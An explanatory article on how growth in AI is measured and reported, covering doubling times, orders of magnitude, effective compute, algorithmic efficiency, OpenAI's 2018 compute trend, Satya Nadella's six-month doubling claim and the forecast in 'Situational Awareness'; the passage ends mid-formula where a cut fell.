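# Conflated units in claims about how fast AI is progressing

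## The quantities and how their growth is written

Most published estimates of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is progressing give a multiple per year or a doubling time. The British radio station Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI becomes twice as good roughly every seven months. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year.

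The seven-month figure is about the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured in hours of a human expert's time. The doubling at Anthropic is a ratio of two rates of improvement, and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, also produced the task-length figure. The 13 is a ratio of dollars paid for the same exam score. Ranking the three figures by size makes no sense because their units differ.

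### From spending to revenue

AI developers spend money on computing and use the computing to build models, which do work that people may pay for. Each of these quantities depends on the ones before it, but rarely in proportion.

Spending is a flow, measured in dollars per quarter or per year. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying that by four gives an annualized figure of almost $40 billion, which is far more than the company spent in any past calendar year because it is growing so fast.

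The money buys or rents chips, which can be counted in several ways. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (Google's AI chips) rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 units. Over the same period, the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Both growth figures are correct, and they differ because the shipments shifted to more powerful chips.

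Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. FLOP/s instead measures a chip's speed in operations per second. With each chip sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP/s, 100,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach Grok 4's total. A developer can raise training compute with more chips, faster chips, fuller use of the chips or a longer run, but run length soon reaches a limit because developers don't want to wait three years for a model.

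Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance than at an earlier date. An efficiency of 3 relative to 2024 means that the same performance now takes a third of the compute it took in 2024. Efficiency is much harder to establish than compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a clear understanding of which changes produce the gains, how large the gains are, and whether they persist at different scales of compute. The paper attributes most of the progress it studies to the switch from older LSTM networks to the transformers used in today's language models, and finds that the benefit of this switch depends on scale. If that is right, no single efficiency factor can apply to both small and large models.

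Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the example of a model with twice the compute and algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance, which is a fourfold increase in effective compute. In METR's fuller definition, the increase between an older and a newer model is the factor by which a team would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. Nobody runs that experiment at full scale, so effective compute always has to be estimated.

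It also rests on a judgement that two models perform equally well. Researchers have often based this judgement on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. METR objects that perplexity does not capture the later stages of training, such as those that produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In its study, METR instead imagined a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value.

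Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, move the chain from inputs to results. The raw unit is the percentage of problems solved. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good ones both score 100%, so a benchmark separates models only during the short time they score in between. To address this, they use results on around 40 benchmarks to estimate one capability number for each of around 200 models, along with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public, continuing version of this method and is measured in points. Anthropic fits its own version, the AECI, partly on internal benchmarks.

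METR's time horizon is also a benchmark result, but in units of time. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model has a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

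Usefulness at work is a separate quantity with no agreed unit. Candidates include hours saved, output per worker, and the share of finished work that an employer would accept. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI. For AI research, two ratios are in use. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI tools increase the amount of work a researcher does in a given time. Progress speed-up is the rate at which capabilities improve divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. The uplift can be much larger than the speed-up, because experiments need chips as well as researchers.

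A price always refers to a particular good. Developers charge per token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models' prices fell by about 7% a year, while the average price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7%. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu's data do not establish any decline, at constant quality, in the price of a completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

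Revenue is price times the amount sold. Fast-growing companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, uses revenue as a measure of progress but accepts that price can diverge from value. Competition from open-source models most likely keeps the price lower. Todd also notes that revenue pays for more compute, which makes the chain a loop. A company's revenue can also rise without any change in its models, because it hired a better sales team or took customers from a rival.

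### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, there are three common ways to write its growth. The growth factor *g* is the multiple per year, as in "4x a year". The other two follow from it:

- doubling time in months = 12 · ln 2 / ln *g*
- orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year = log₁₀ *g*

A quantity that grows 4x a year doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is 6 months. A quantity with a doubling time of 3.4 months doubles 12/3.4, or about 3.53, times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.53, or about 11.5x a year. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2x a year.

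Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth of training compute in all three forms: 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOM a year. A reader who saw these in three separate articles might well mistake them for three findings. Conversely, similar rates can come from different kinds of evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of algorithmic efficiency: a halving of the compute requirement every 8 months, a gain of 4x a year, and a gain of 3x a year. These convert to similar halving times of 8, 6 and about 7½ months. But the 3x is inferred from the prices of open models after correcting for cheaper hardware, and the 4x is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

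A price that falls 13-fold has fallen by 92%, and "1,300% cheaper" is meaningless. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) also states its 13-fold annual fall as 47% per quarter. At that rate, 53% of the price remains after one quarter and about 8% (0.53⁴) after four, a fall of nearly 13-fold. Economists often prefer natural logarithms, and Zhu's 40% annual decline appears in the paper as a log rate of 0.51.

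When two quantities are multiplied, their growth factors multiply and their OOMs of growth add. If training compute grew 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute would grow 12x a year, or 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 OOMs. Doubling times neither add nor multiply, so in this example the two inputs would double every 6 and 7.6 months, and their product every 3.3 months.

"Annualized" has two meanings as well. For an amount, such as a quarter's spending, it means multiplying by four. For growth, it means raising the quarter's growth factor to the fourth power, so revenue that rises 68% in one quarter is growing at about 8x annualized, assuming three more such quarters follow. Todd reports that the leading AI companies grew 4.7x over the full year 2025 and "8x annualised to date" in 2026. Unlike the 2025 figure, the 2026 figure is partly a projection.

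### Levels, rates and changes in the rate

A model's score, a chip count and a price are levels. A rate is the change in a level over time, and an acceleration is a change in the rate. Exponential growth makes this distinction less clear. If training compute grows 4x every year, people in this field usually call the growth steady because the growth factor is constant, and it appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis. Many people would call it acceleration because it adds far more FLOP in the fifth year than in the first, but the field's convention is more useful.

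Under that convention, "twice as fast" means twice as many OOMs a year and half the doubling time, so the annual growth factor is squared. Doubling the speed of 4x annual growth gives 16x a year, not 8x.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) | OOMs per year | Growth factor at twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 | 0.30 | 4x |
| 3.2x | 7.2 | 0.50 | 10x |
| 4x | 6 | 0.60 | 16x |
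| 10x | 3.6 | 1.00 | 100x |
| 11.5x | 3.4 | 1.06 | about 133x |

METR had to define a threefold acceleration carefully when it asked forecasters about one. It asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute had grown 4x a year over those six years (an invented figure), the total growth would be about 4,100-fold, and matching that in two years would require growth of 64x a year. A forecaster who took "three times faster" to mean 12x a year would have considered a much lower threshold. METR saw signs in the written rationales that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently.

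Any claim of acceleration also needs a baseline. Chan and Huamani compare Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. The claim also needs a test, because noise often makes a straight line look curved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Fast growth is not evidence for or against acceleration in such a test, since a quantity can grow 10x a year for a decade without accelerating.

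### What "twice" means on different scales

The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, a ratio of 1.36, and about 293 and 283 in kelvins, a ratio of 1.04. Only the kelvin ratio has a physical meaning, because only the Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Celsius is an interval scale, which means that the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but the zero is arbitrary. Kelvin is a ratio scale, and so are dollars, kilograms and FLOP.

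Exam marks are a weaker scale still. Suppose one student gets 80 marks and another gets 40. The first has twice the marks, but hardly twice the knowledge. If the exam had ten more questions that everyone could answer, the marks would be 90 and 50, a ratio of 1.8, though neither student would know any more. The steps also need not be equal, since going from 40 to 50 may take a week of study and going from 90 to 100 may take a year. We can conclude with some confidence only that the first student knows more than the second. A scale that gives only an order is called ordinal.

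Calling one model "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale of capability, which no one has. The ECI is at best an interval scale, so a model at 150 points is not 50% more capable than a model at 100. Its unit is also set by convention. Ho and colleagues put the yearly advance of the best models at about 0.6 units, while Epoch AI now gives 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods, but most of the gap comes from a change of unit. The time horizon does have a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon. But this is a doubling of task length, and concluding that the model is "twice as good" requires an extra assumption that is not part of METR's method.

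On an interval scale, one rate of progress can be twice another, wherever the zero lies. If the ECI rose 14 points in one year and 28 in the next, progress on that scale was twice as fast in the second year. So "improving twice as fast" can be a sound statement about an index even where "twice as capable" is not. This depends on the steps being truly equal, which is hard to ensure. Two indices can rank models almost identically and still give very different rates of improvement. Zhu fitted a similar capability scale, then removed six benchmarks with signs of contamination (test questions that may have leaked into training data). The ranking of the models barely moved, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. Yet the yearly fall in quality-adjusted price, which depends on the spacing between models, shrank by 0.40 and 0.51 in logs under two of the three statistical treatments.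 The paper's headline rate is itself 0.51.

### The frontier and a fixed level of performance

Progress at the frontier is a rise in the best performance any model achieves, regardless of cost. The other kind of progress is reaching an existing level of performance for less money. Its usual measure is price at fixed performance, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score.

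Zhu illustrates the difference with three imaginary models of capability 1, 2 and 4, released at equal intervals, each a little cheaper than the last. A customer who always buys the newest model pays almost the same while capability quadruples, so the price per unit of capability falls steeply. Either kind of progress can also happen without the other. If the best models stopped improving, competition and better chips could still lower the price of their existing capabilities. A developer can also advance the frontier with a model so large that each answer costs more than before.

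A rate measured at fixed performance should also be reported with the performance level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which token prices at constant benchmark performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 per year, depending on the level.

Training compute has the same two sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks models that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model, and calls the trend "catch-up" progress. Unlike the first developer to reach a level, later developers know that it is reachable and can train a small model on a large model's answers. The compute needed to match last year's best model may therefore fall very quickly while a leading laboratory, with the same chips as last year, finds new capabilities no easier to reach.

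## OpenAI's 2018 claim that training compute doubles every 3.4 months

OpenAI published a short analysis, *AI and compute*, on May 16, 2018. It found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising more than 300,000-fold in total.

### Which training runs OpenAI counted

OpenAI wanted to measure an input to AI progress, and it chose compute because it considered algorithms and data hard to track. It counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data center, because it thought that measure was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

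The chart shows 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs DeepMind presented in late 2017. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The fitted line therefore describes unusually large runs and is weak evidence about the typical model.

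Where a paper described its network fully, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and a third of their rated speed, assuming that the chips did useful work at that rate. For AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, this second method gives about 5.0×10^17 FLOP, and the direct count gives 4.7×10^17. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

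The top of that range, however, depends on how training compute is defined. A 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet implies about 1.4×10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's list of notable models gives only 6.5×10^20 FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet. The list probably leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce its training data, which took most of its compute. Without those games, compute grew about 4x a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero instead of 12x. Google's 2016 translation system also supports the steep trend. OpenAI roughly estimates that the system used almost 15,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is growth of 11x a year over four years.

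### The comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI calculated that a two-year doubling would have produced only a 7-fold increase over the same period. OpenAI's earlier wording, quoted by the research project AI Impacts, used an 18-month doubling for Moore's law, which gave a 12-fold increase. It put the doubling time for training compute at 3.5 months.

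The comparison with Moore's law was reasonable because when OpenAI extended its data back to 1959, it found that the compute used to train AI systems had doubled at roughly that rate, about every two years, until 2012. After 2012, compute grew far faster than better chips alone would allow.

The two doubling times measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that AI improves seven times as fast as chips. Moore's law describes an engineering gain, since a buyer gets more transistors for about the same money. Training compute also rises when a developer buys more of the same chips, just as a haulage company can double its freight by doubling its fleet, without any improvement in the trucks.

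Most of the growth in compute between two of OpenAI's own entries came from using more chips. AlexNet used 2 chips for about 5.5 days, while Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from 2016, used 800 chips for 28 days. Compute rose about 5,400-fold between the two, with a factor of 400 from the number of chips, about 5 from the running time and about 2.7 from the speed of each chip. OpenAI likewise attributed the overall trend mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

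### What became of the trend

Growth in training compute slowed at about the time OpenAI published its analysis. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that the compute of the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, only twice the multiple that OpenAI had found for 2017.

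Lohn and Musser also calculated that, if the old trend continued, a single leading model would cost more than the US gross domestic product by June 2026, or by November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years. Both dates have passed. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Had the 3.4-month doubling continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 2×10^31 FLOP, more than 40,000 times as much as Grok 4.

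OpenAI had warned that cost would eventually limit the trend. For the short term, it said only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would end, but the trend slowed almost immediately.

Epoch AI analyzed data up to May 2024 on models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2x a year (90% confidence interval 3.6x to 4.9x). That estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. With them included, the later rate is 3.3x. Epoch AI is not sure what caused the slowdown. One plausible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Consistent with this, Epoch AI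 estimates that a laboratory investing under $30 million can rent chips with almost no delay, while a very large data center costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, that rate multiplies compute by about 3,000, while OpenAI's rate would multiply it by about 200,000.

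The growth rate still depends on which models are counted. In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but these models started far below the largest systems of other kinds and were catching up. Recent estimates also rest on weaker evidence than older ones, because developers now disclose less. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on the leading closed models have been limited since early 2025.

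### Chips, running time and money

Epoch AI estimates that for large models since 2018, the number of chips has grown 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the training time 1.53x. Together these multiply to about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measures for compute directly, because different models lack data on different factors. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The share of a chip's rated speed that developers actually achieve also seems to have improved slightly, but only 22 models had data on it.

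Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to compute growth soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. The largest language models are on course to reach that length around 2027. If run length then stayed constant, the other two factors would make training compute grow only about 2.4x a year, unless developers added chips faster than before.

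The same total can also be expressed as dollars multiplied by operations per dollar, so spending is not an additional factor in the previous product. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs rises 3.5x a year, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. These multiply to 5.2x, close to the 5x for training compute, although the periods differ. On these figures, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending more money. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude, or about 3.1x, a year for systems published between 2009 and 2022.

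Chip performance per dollar is the closest of these quantities to Moore's law, and it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% growth a year. Epoch AI calculates it from the rated speed and price of the chips sold in each quarter. It barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a rate measured over a single year depends heavily on which year is chosen.

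| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, OpenAI's selected runs | 11.5x | 3.4 months | 2012 to 2017 |
| Training compute, largest language models | 5x | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4x | 6 months | to 2026 |
| Cost of training runs | 3.5x | 6.6 months | recent trend |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | 7.6 months | to 2026 |
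| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

The two rates for company spending come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026. They cover all of a company's computing, including answering users' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and that in 2025 OpenAI split it roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. A company can therefore quadruple its compute spending without enlarging its largest training run.

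Growth at these rates also requires enough chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so for a few years they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. After that, growth of 4x a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. In 2018, OpenAI estimated the world's entire hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and judged that absolute limits were far away.

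### Satya Nadella's six-month doubling

Some early coverage was careful about what was doubling. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* names compute in its headline and explains that Moore's law concerns transistors. But it spread the 300,000-fold rise over six years, which would make the doubling time four months. The rise took about five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

The step from compute to AI progress is plainer in a later figure that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used in a series of speeches. In May 2024, according to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024), he compared Moore's law with the scaling laws of neural networks, which he said were "doubling every six months", a phrase that doesn't specify what quantity doubles. By October he had specified it, referring to "performance doubling every six months" in *Berlin Germany AI Tour Keynote* (Nadella, 2024).

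He repeated the comparison at Microsoft's Ignite conference on November 19, 2024. In the official transcript, Nadella (2024) first attributes a doubling of performance every 18 months to Moore's law and then adds: "With AI, we've now started to see that doubling every six months". Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* had the headline "AI capabilities double every six months". It also moved the words "with AI" to the end of the sentence about Moore's law. Read that way, the quotation means that AI used to double every 18 months and now doubles three times as fast, but Nadella does not describe such an acceleration in the transcript.

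Training compute fits a six-month doubling best. That rate is 4x a year, and Epoch AI had measured 4.1x a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024. Nadella's version in *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (2025) supports this reading. He dated the trend from 2010, linked it to graphics chips and pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training), and said that "capacity" was doubling.

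Other versions of Nadella's claim use different measures. In an October 2024 report by IT-Online, Nadella's law covers compute, data and algorithms together, which would be closer to effective compute, a measure that doubles faster than training compute alone. In Berlin he went on to mention "performance per dollar per watt", but chip performance per dollar grows far too slowly to double every six months. Windows Central later reported him as saying that the performance of Microsoft's AI models was doubling every six months because of pretraining, inference (running the finished model) and system design. If performance means benchmark scores, it cannot keep doubling, because those scores have a maximum of 100%.

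### From compute to prediction error

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's prediction error falls as its developer adds compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Unlike Moore's law, it does not describe a trend over time, so Nadella was wrong to call the six-month doubling a scaling law. How quickly developers add compute depends largely on their budgets.

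For compute, a common form of the law is

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C is training compute, and E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. A and α are constants that researchers fit to their data. Suppose that α is 0.05 (an illustrative value) and that the removable part of the error starts at 1. Ten times the compute reduces it to 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79 and a thousand times to 0.71. Each step removes less error than the one before and costs ten times as much compute. With this exponent, OpenAI's entire 300,000-fold increase would reduce the removable error to 0.53, or by slightly less than half.

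A small fall in prediction error may still make a model much more useful, for example if its programs now work where they previously almost worked. The formula does not cover this change in usefulness. The relationship between compute and performance also varies between fields. Epoch AI notes that doubling the compute budget did not always bring the same improvement, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* warns of diminishing returns for many capabilities. An annual growth factor for compute therefore cannot be used as a growth factor for capability, even where more compute reliably helps.

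Compute still has advantages as a measure. The same unit applies to image classifiers, game players and language models, and outsiders can estimate it from a few published facts, which is partly why some laws set thresholds in FLOP. The slower trend of 4x a year has also held up well. Extended from GPT-3 in 2020, it gives 1×10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4×10^25 for December 2023. Epoch AI's estimates for the largest models released in those months, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, are 2×10^25 and 5×10^25. Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade to increases in scale, and calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

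Even if training compute is a good predictor of progress, it can miss the most important result of a year. OpenAI listed several influential papers that had needed little compute, including the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The transformer's training run used about 8×10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/18,000 of what OpenAI's trend implies for AlphaGo Zero, which appeared four months later.

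## Algorithmic efficiency and the orders of magnitude in "Situational Awareness"

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips, so forecasters often count them as extra compute. The best-known forecast of this kind is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He counted the orders of magnitude (OOMs) between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), then estimated how many more would follow by the end of 2027. He expected a similar number to bring a similar jump in ability.

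### The sum

Aschenbrenner added orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute to OOMs of algorithmic efficiency. His third term, "unhobbling", covers changes that bring out abilities a trained model already has, such as training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step or giving it tools.

| Term | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs | Epoch AI's estimates, then expected spending |
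| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 | Two statistical studies and judgement |
| Unhobbling | no figure | no figure | Examples |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 | |

The past compute figure is the best supported in the table. The compute forecast depends on how much companies would spend on a data center. Tens of billions of dollars would buy 2 OOMs, and $100 billion or more would buy 3.

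The essay's best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of 100,000, is higher than its own trends imply. Aschenbrenner put growth in compute and efficiency at about half an OOM a year each, which adds up to 4 OOMs in four years, a factor of 10,000. The total would reach 5 if compute grew by 3 OOMs, the essay's upper figure, instead of 2. It would also reach 5 if the count started in 2022, when OpenAI reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4, but the essay counts only four years.

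Aschenbrenner's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year comes from a study of image classifiers and a study of language models, and he rounded both results up. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the image study found 0.4 OOMs a year. Over four years, that rate gives a 40-fold gain, compared with 100-fold at 0.5 OOMs a year. He did not apply the full trend to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2. Instead, he estimated 1 to 2 OOMs by combining published gains, such as a factor of 3 or more from a better balance between model size and training data.

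He also used falling prices as evidence. The essay charts the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and reports that it fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. Aschenbrenner's notes break this into a 20-fold drop from Google's Minerva to GPT-4, largely because Minerva had to attempt each problem 64 times, and a 30-fold drop from GPT-4 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which together make 600-fold. Both factors concern the cost of running a model, which can fall without any reduction in the compute needed to train one. Training a small model for unusually long can even make it cheaper to run while lowering its training efficiency. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that training efficiency and running efficiency may differ, but pointed out that many improvements raise both.

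Aschenbrenner drew a further inference from GPT-4 launching at about the same price per token as GPT-3. If price follows the number of parameters, and parameters grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute, then an unchanged price means that better algorithms supplied half of the increase in OOMs. He called this calculation naive. It also assumes that OpenAI's profit margin and hardware costs had not changed.

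Aschenbrenner gave no number for unhobbling, because its examples come in different units. Training on human feedback made a small model as popular with human raters as one more than 100 times larger. Step-by-step reasoning improved results on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. On METR's tasks for AI agents, unhobbling raised the success rate of the same underlying model from 5% to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner judged these gains roughly similar in size to the other two terms, but left them out of the total. For models that think for longer, he counted OOMs of words written. He converted 4 of those into about 3 OOMs of training compute, using a ratio from experiments on the board game Hex.

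The last step is to convert OOMs into ability. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size. But nobody has measured how many years of schooling an OOM corresponds to. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests about one standard deviation of human performance per OOM, with big error bars, while a comparison with brain size and IQ gives perhaps 2 to 6. Five OOMs could then mean anything from 5 to 30 standard deviations.

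### Effective compute as a product

The formula behind the sum is

E = C · A

where E is effective compute, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some earlier date. (The scaling law in the previous section used the letters E and A for other quantities.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log C + log A

This is why OOMs can be added. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12x a year (4x from compute and 3x from efficiency). Over four years, it grows about 21,000-fold, which is 256x from compute multiplied by 81x from efficiency.

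To estimate A, a researcher could follow METR's definition in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* and scale up the old algorithms until they match the new model. Researchers usually train a model with the new algorithms only until it matches the old model instead, which takes much less compute.

Both comparisons give the same A if the old and new algorithms have parallel curves when performance is plotted against the logarithm of compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI uses parallel curves in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) but warns that they are an oversimplification. If the curves are not parallel, the gain at the old level of performance differs from the gain at the frontier.

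*Situational Awareness* treats reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities and improving performance at the frontier as the same gain. Aschenbrenner wrote that half an order of magnitude a year means the same performance for 100 times less compute after four years "and concomitantly, much higher performance for the same compute". His remark that a leading laboratory could train a GPT-4-level model in a minute in 2027, instead of three months, requires only the first gain, but his forecast of an automated AI researcher depends on the second, for which there is much less evidence.

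### Less compute for the same score

The clearest measurement comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took AlexNet's 2012 accuracy as a fixed target, retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach it. By 2019 the number of operations needed had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half as many operations per pass.

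Even this simple measure depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the newer networks during training often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

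Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This figure equals the 300,000-fold rise in training compute that OpenAI reported, multiplied by 25, the efficiency gain of the best image network of 2018. It therefore combines the compute of a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, with the efficiency of image classifiers.

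Language models are harder to compare, because old and new ones rarely took the same tests. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared the models' perplexity on three standard collections of English text. They had usable data for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law of the form

L = a / N^α + b / D^β

where L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year even when the real ones stayed the same, and took that growth as algorithmic progress. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of efficiency.

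In the language-model study that Aschenbrenner relied on, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, which is 2.8x or 0.45 OOMs a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3x down to 1.8x a year. The version presented at NeurIPS kept the 8-month estimate but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64x down to 1.5x a year. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out nearly everything that Aschenbrenner called unhobbling.

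The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, but some laboratories have better methods and data than others. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

### More capability from the same compute

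Some estimates start from what models can do. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper of 2025, Ho and colleagues related the capability score of each model, which they had fitted from many benchmarks, to its training compute:

capability = k · ln C + b

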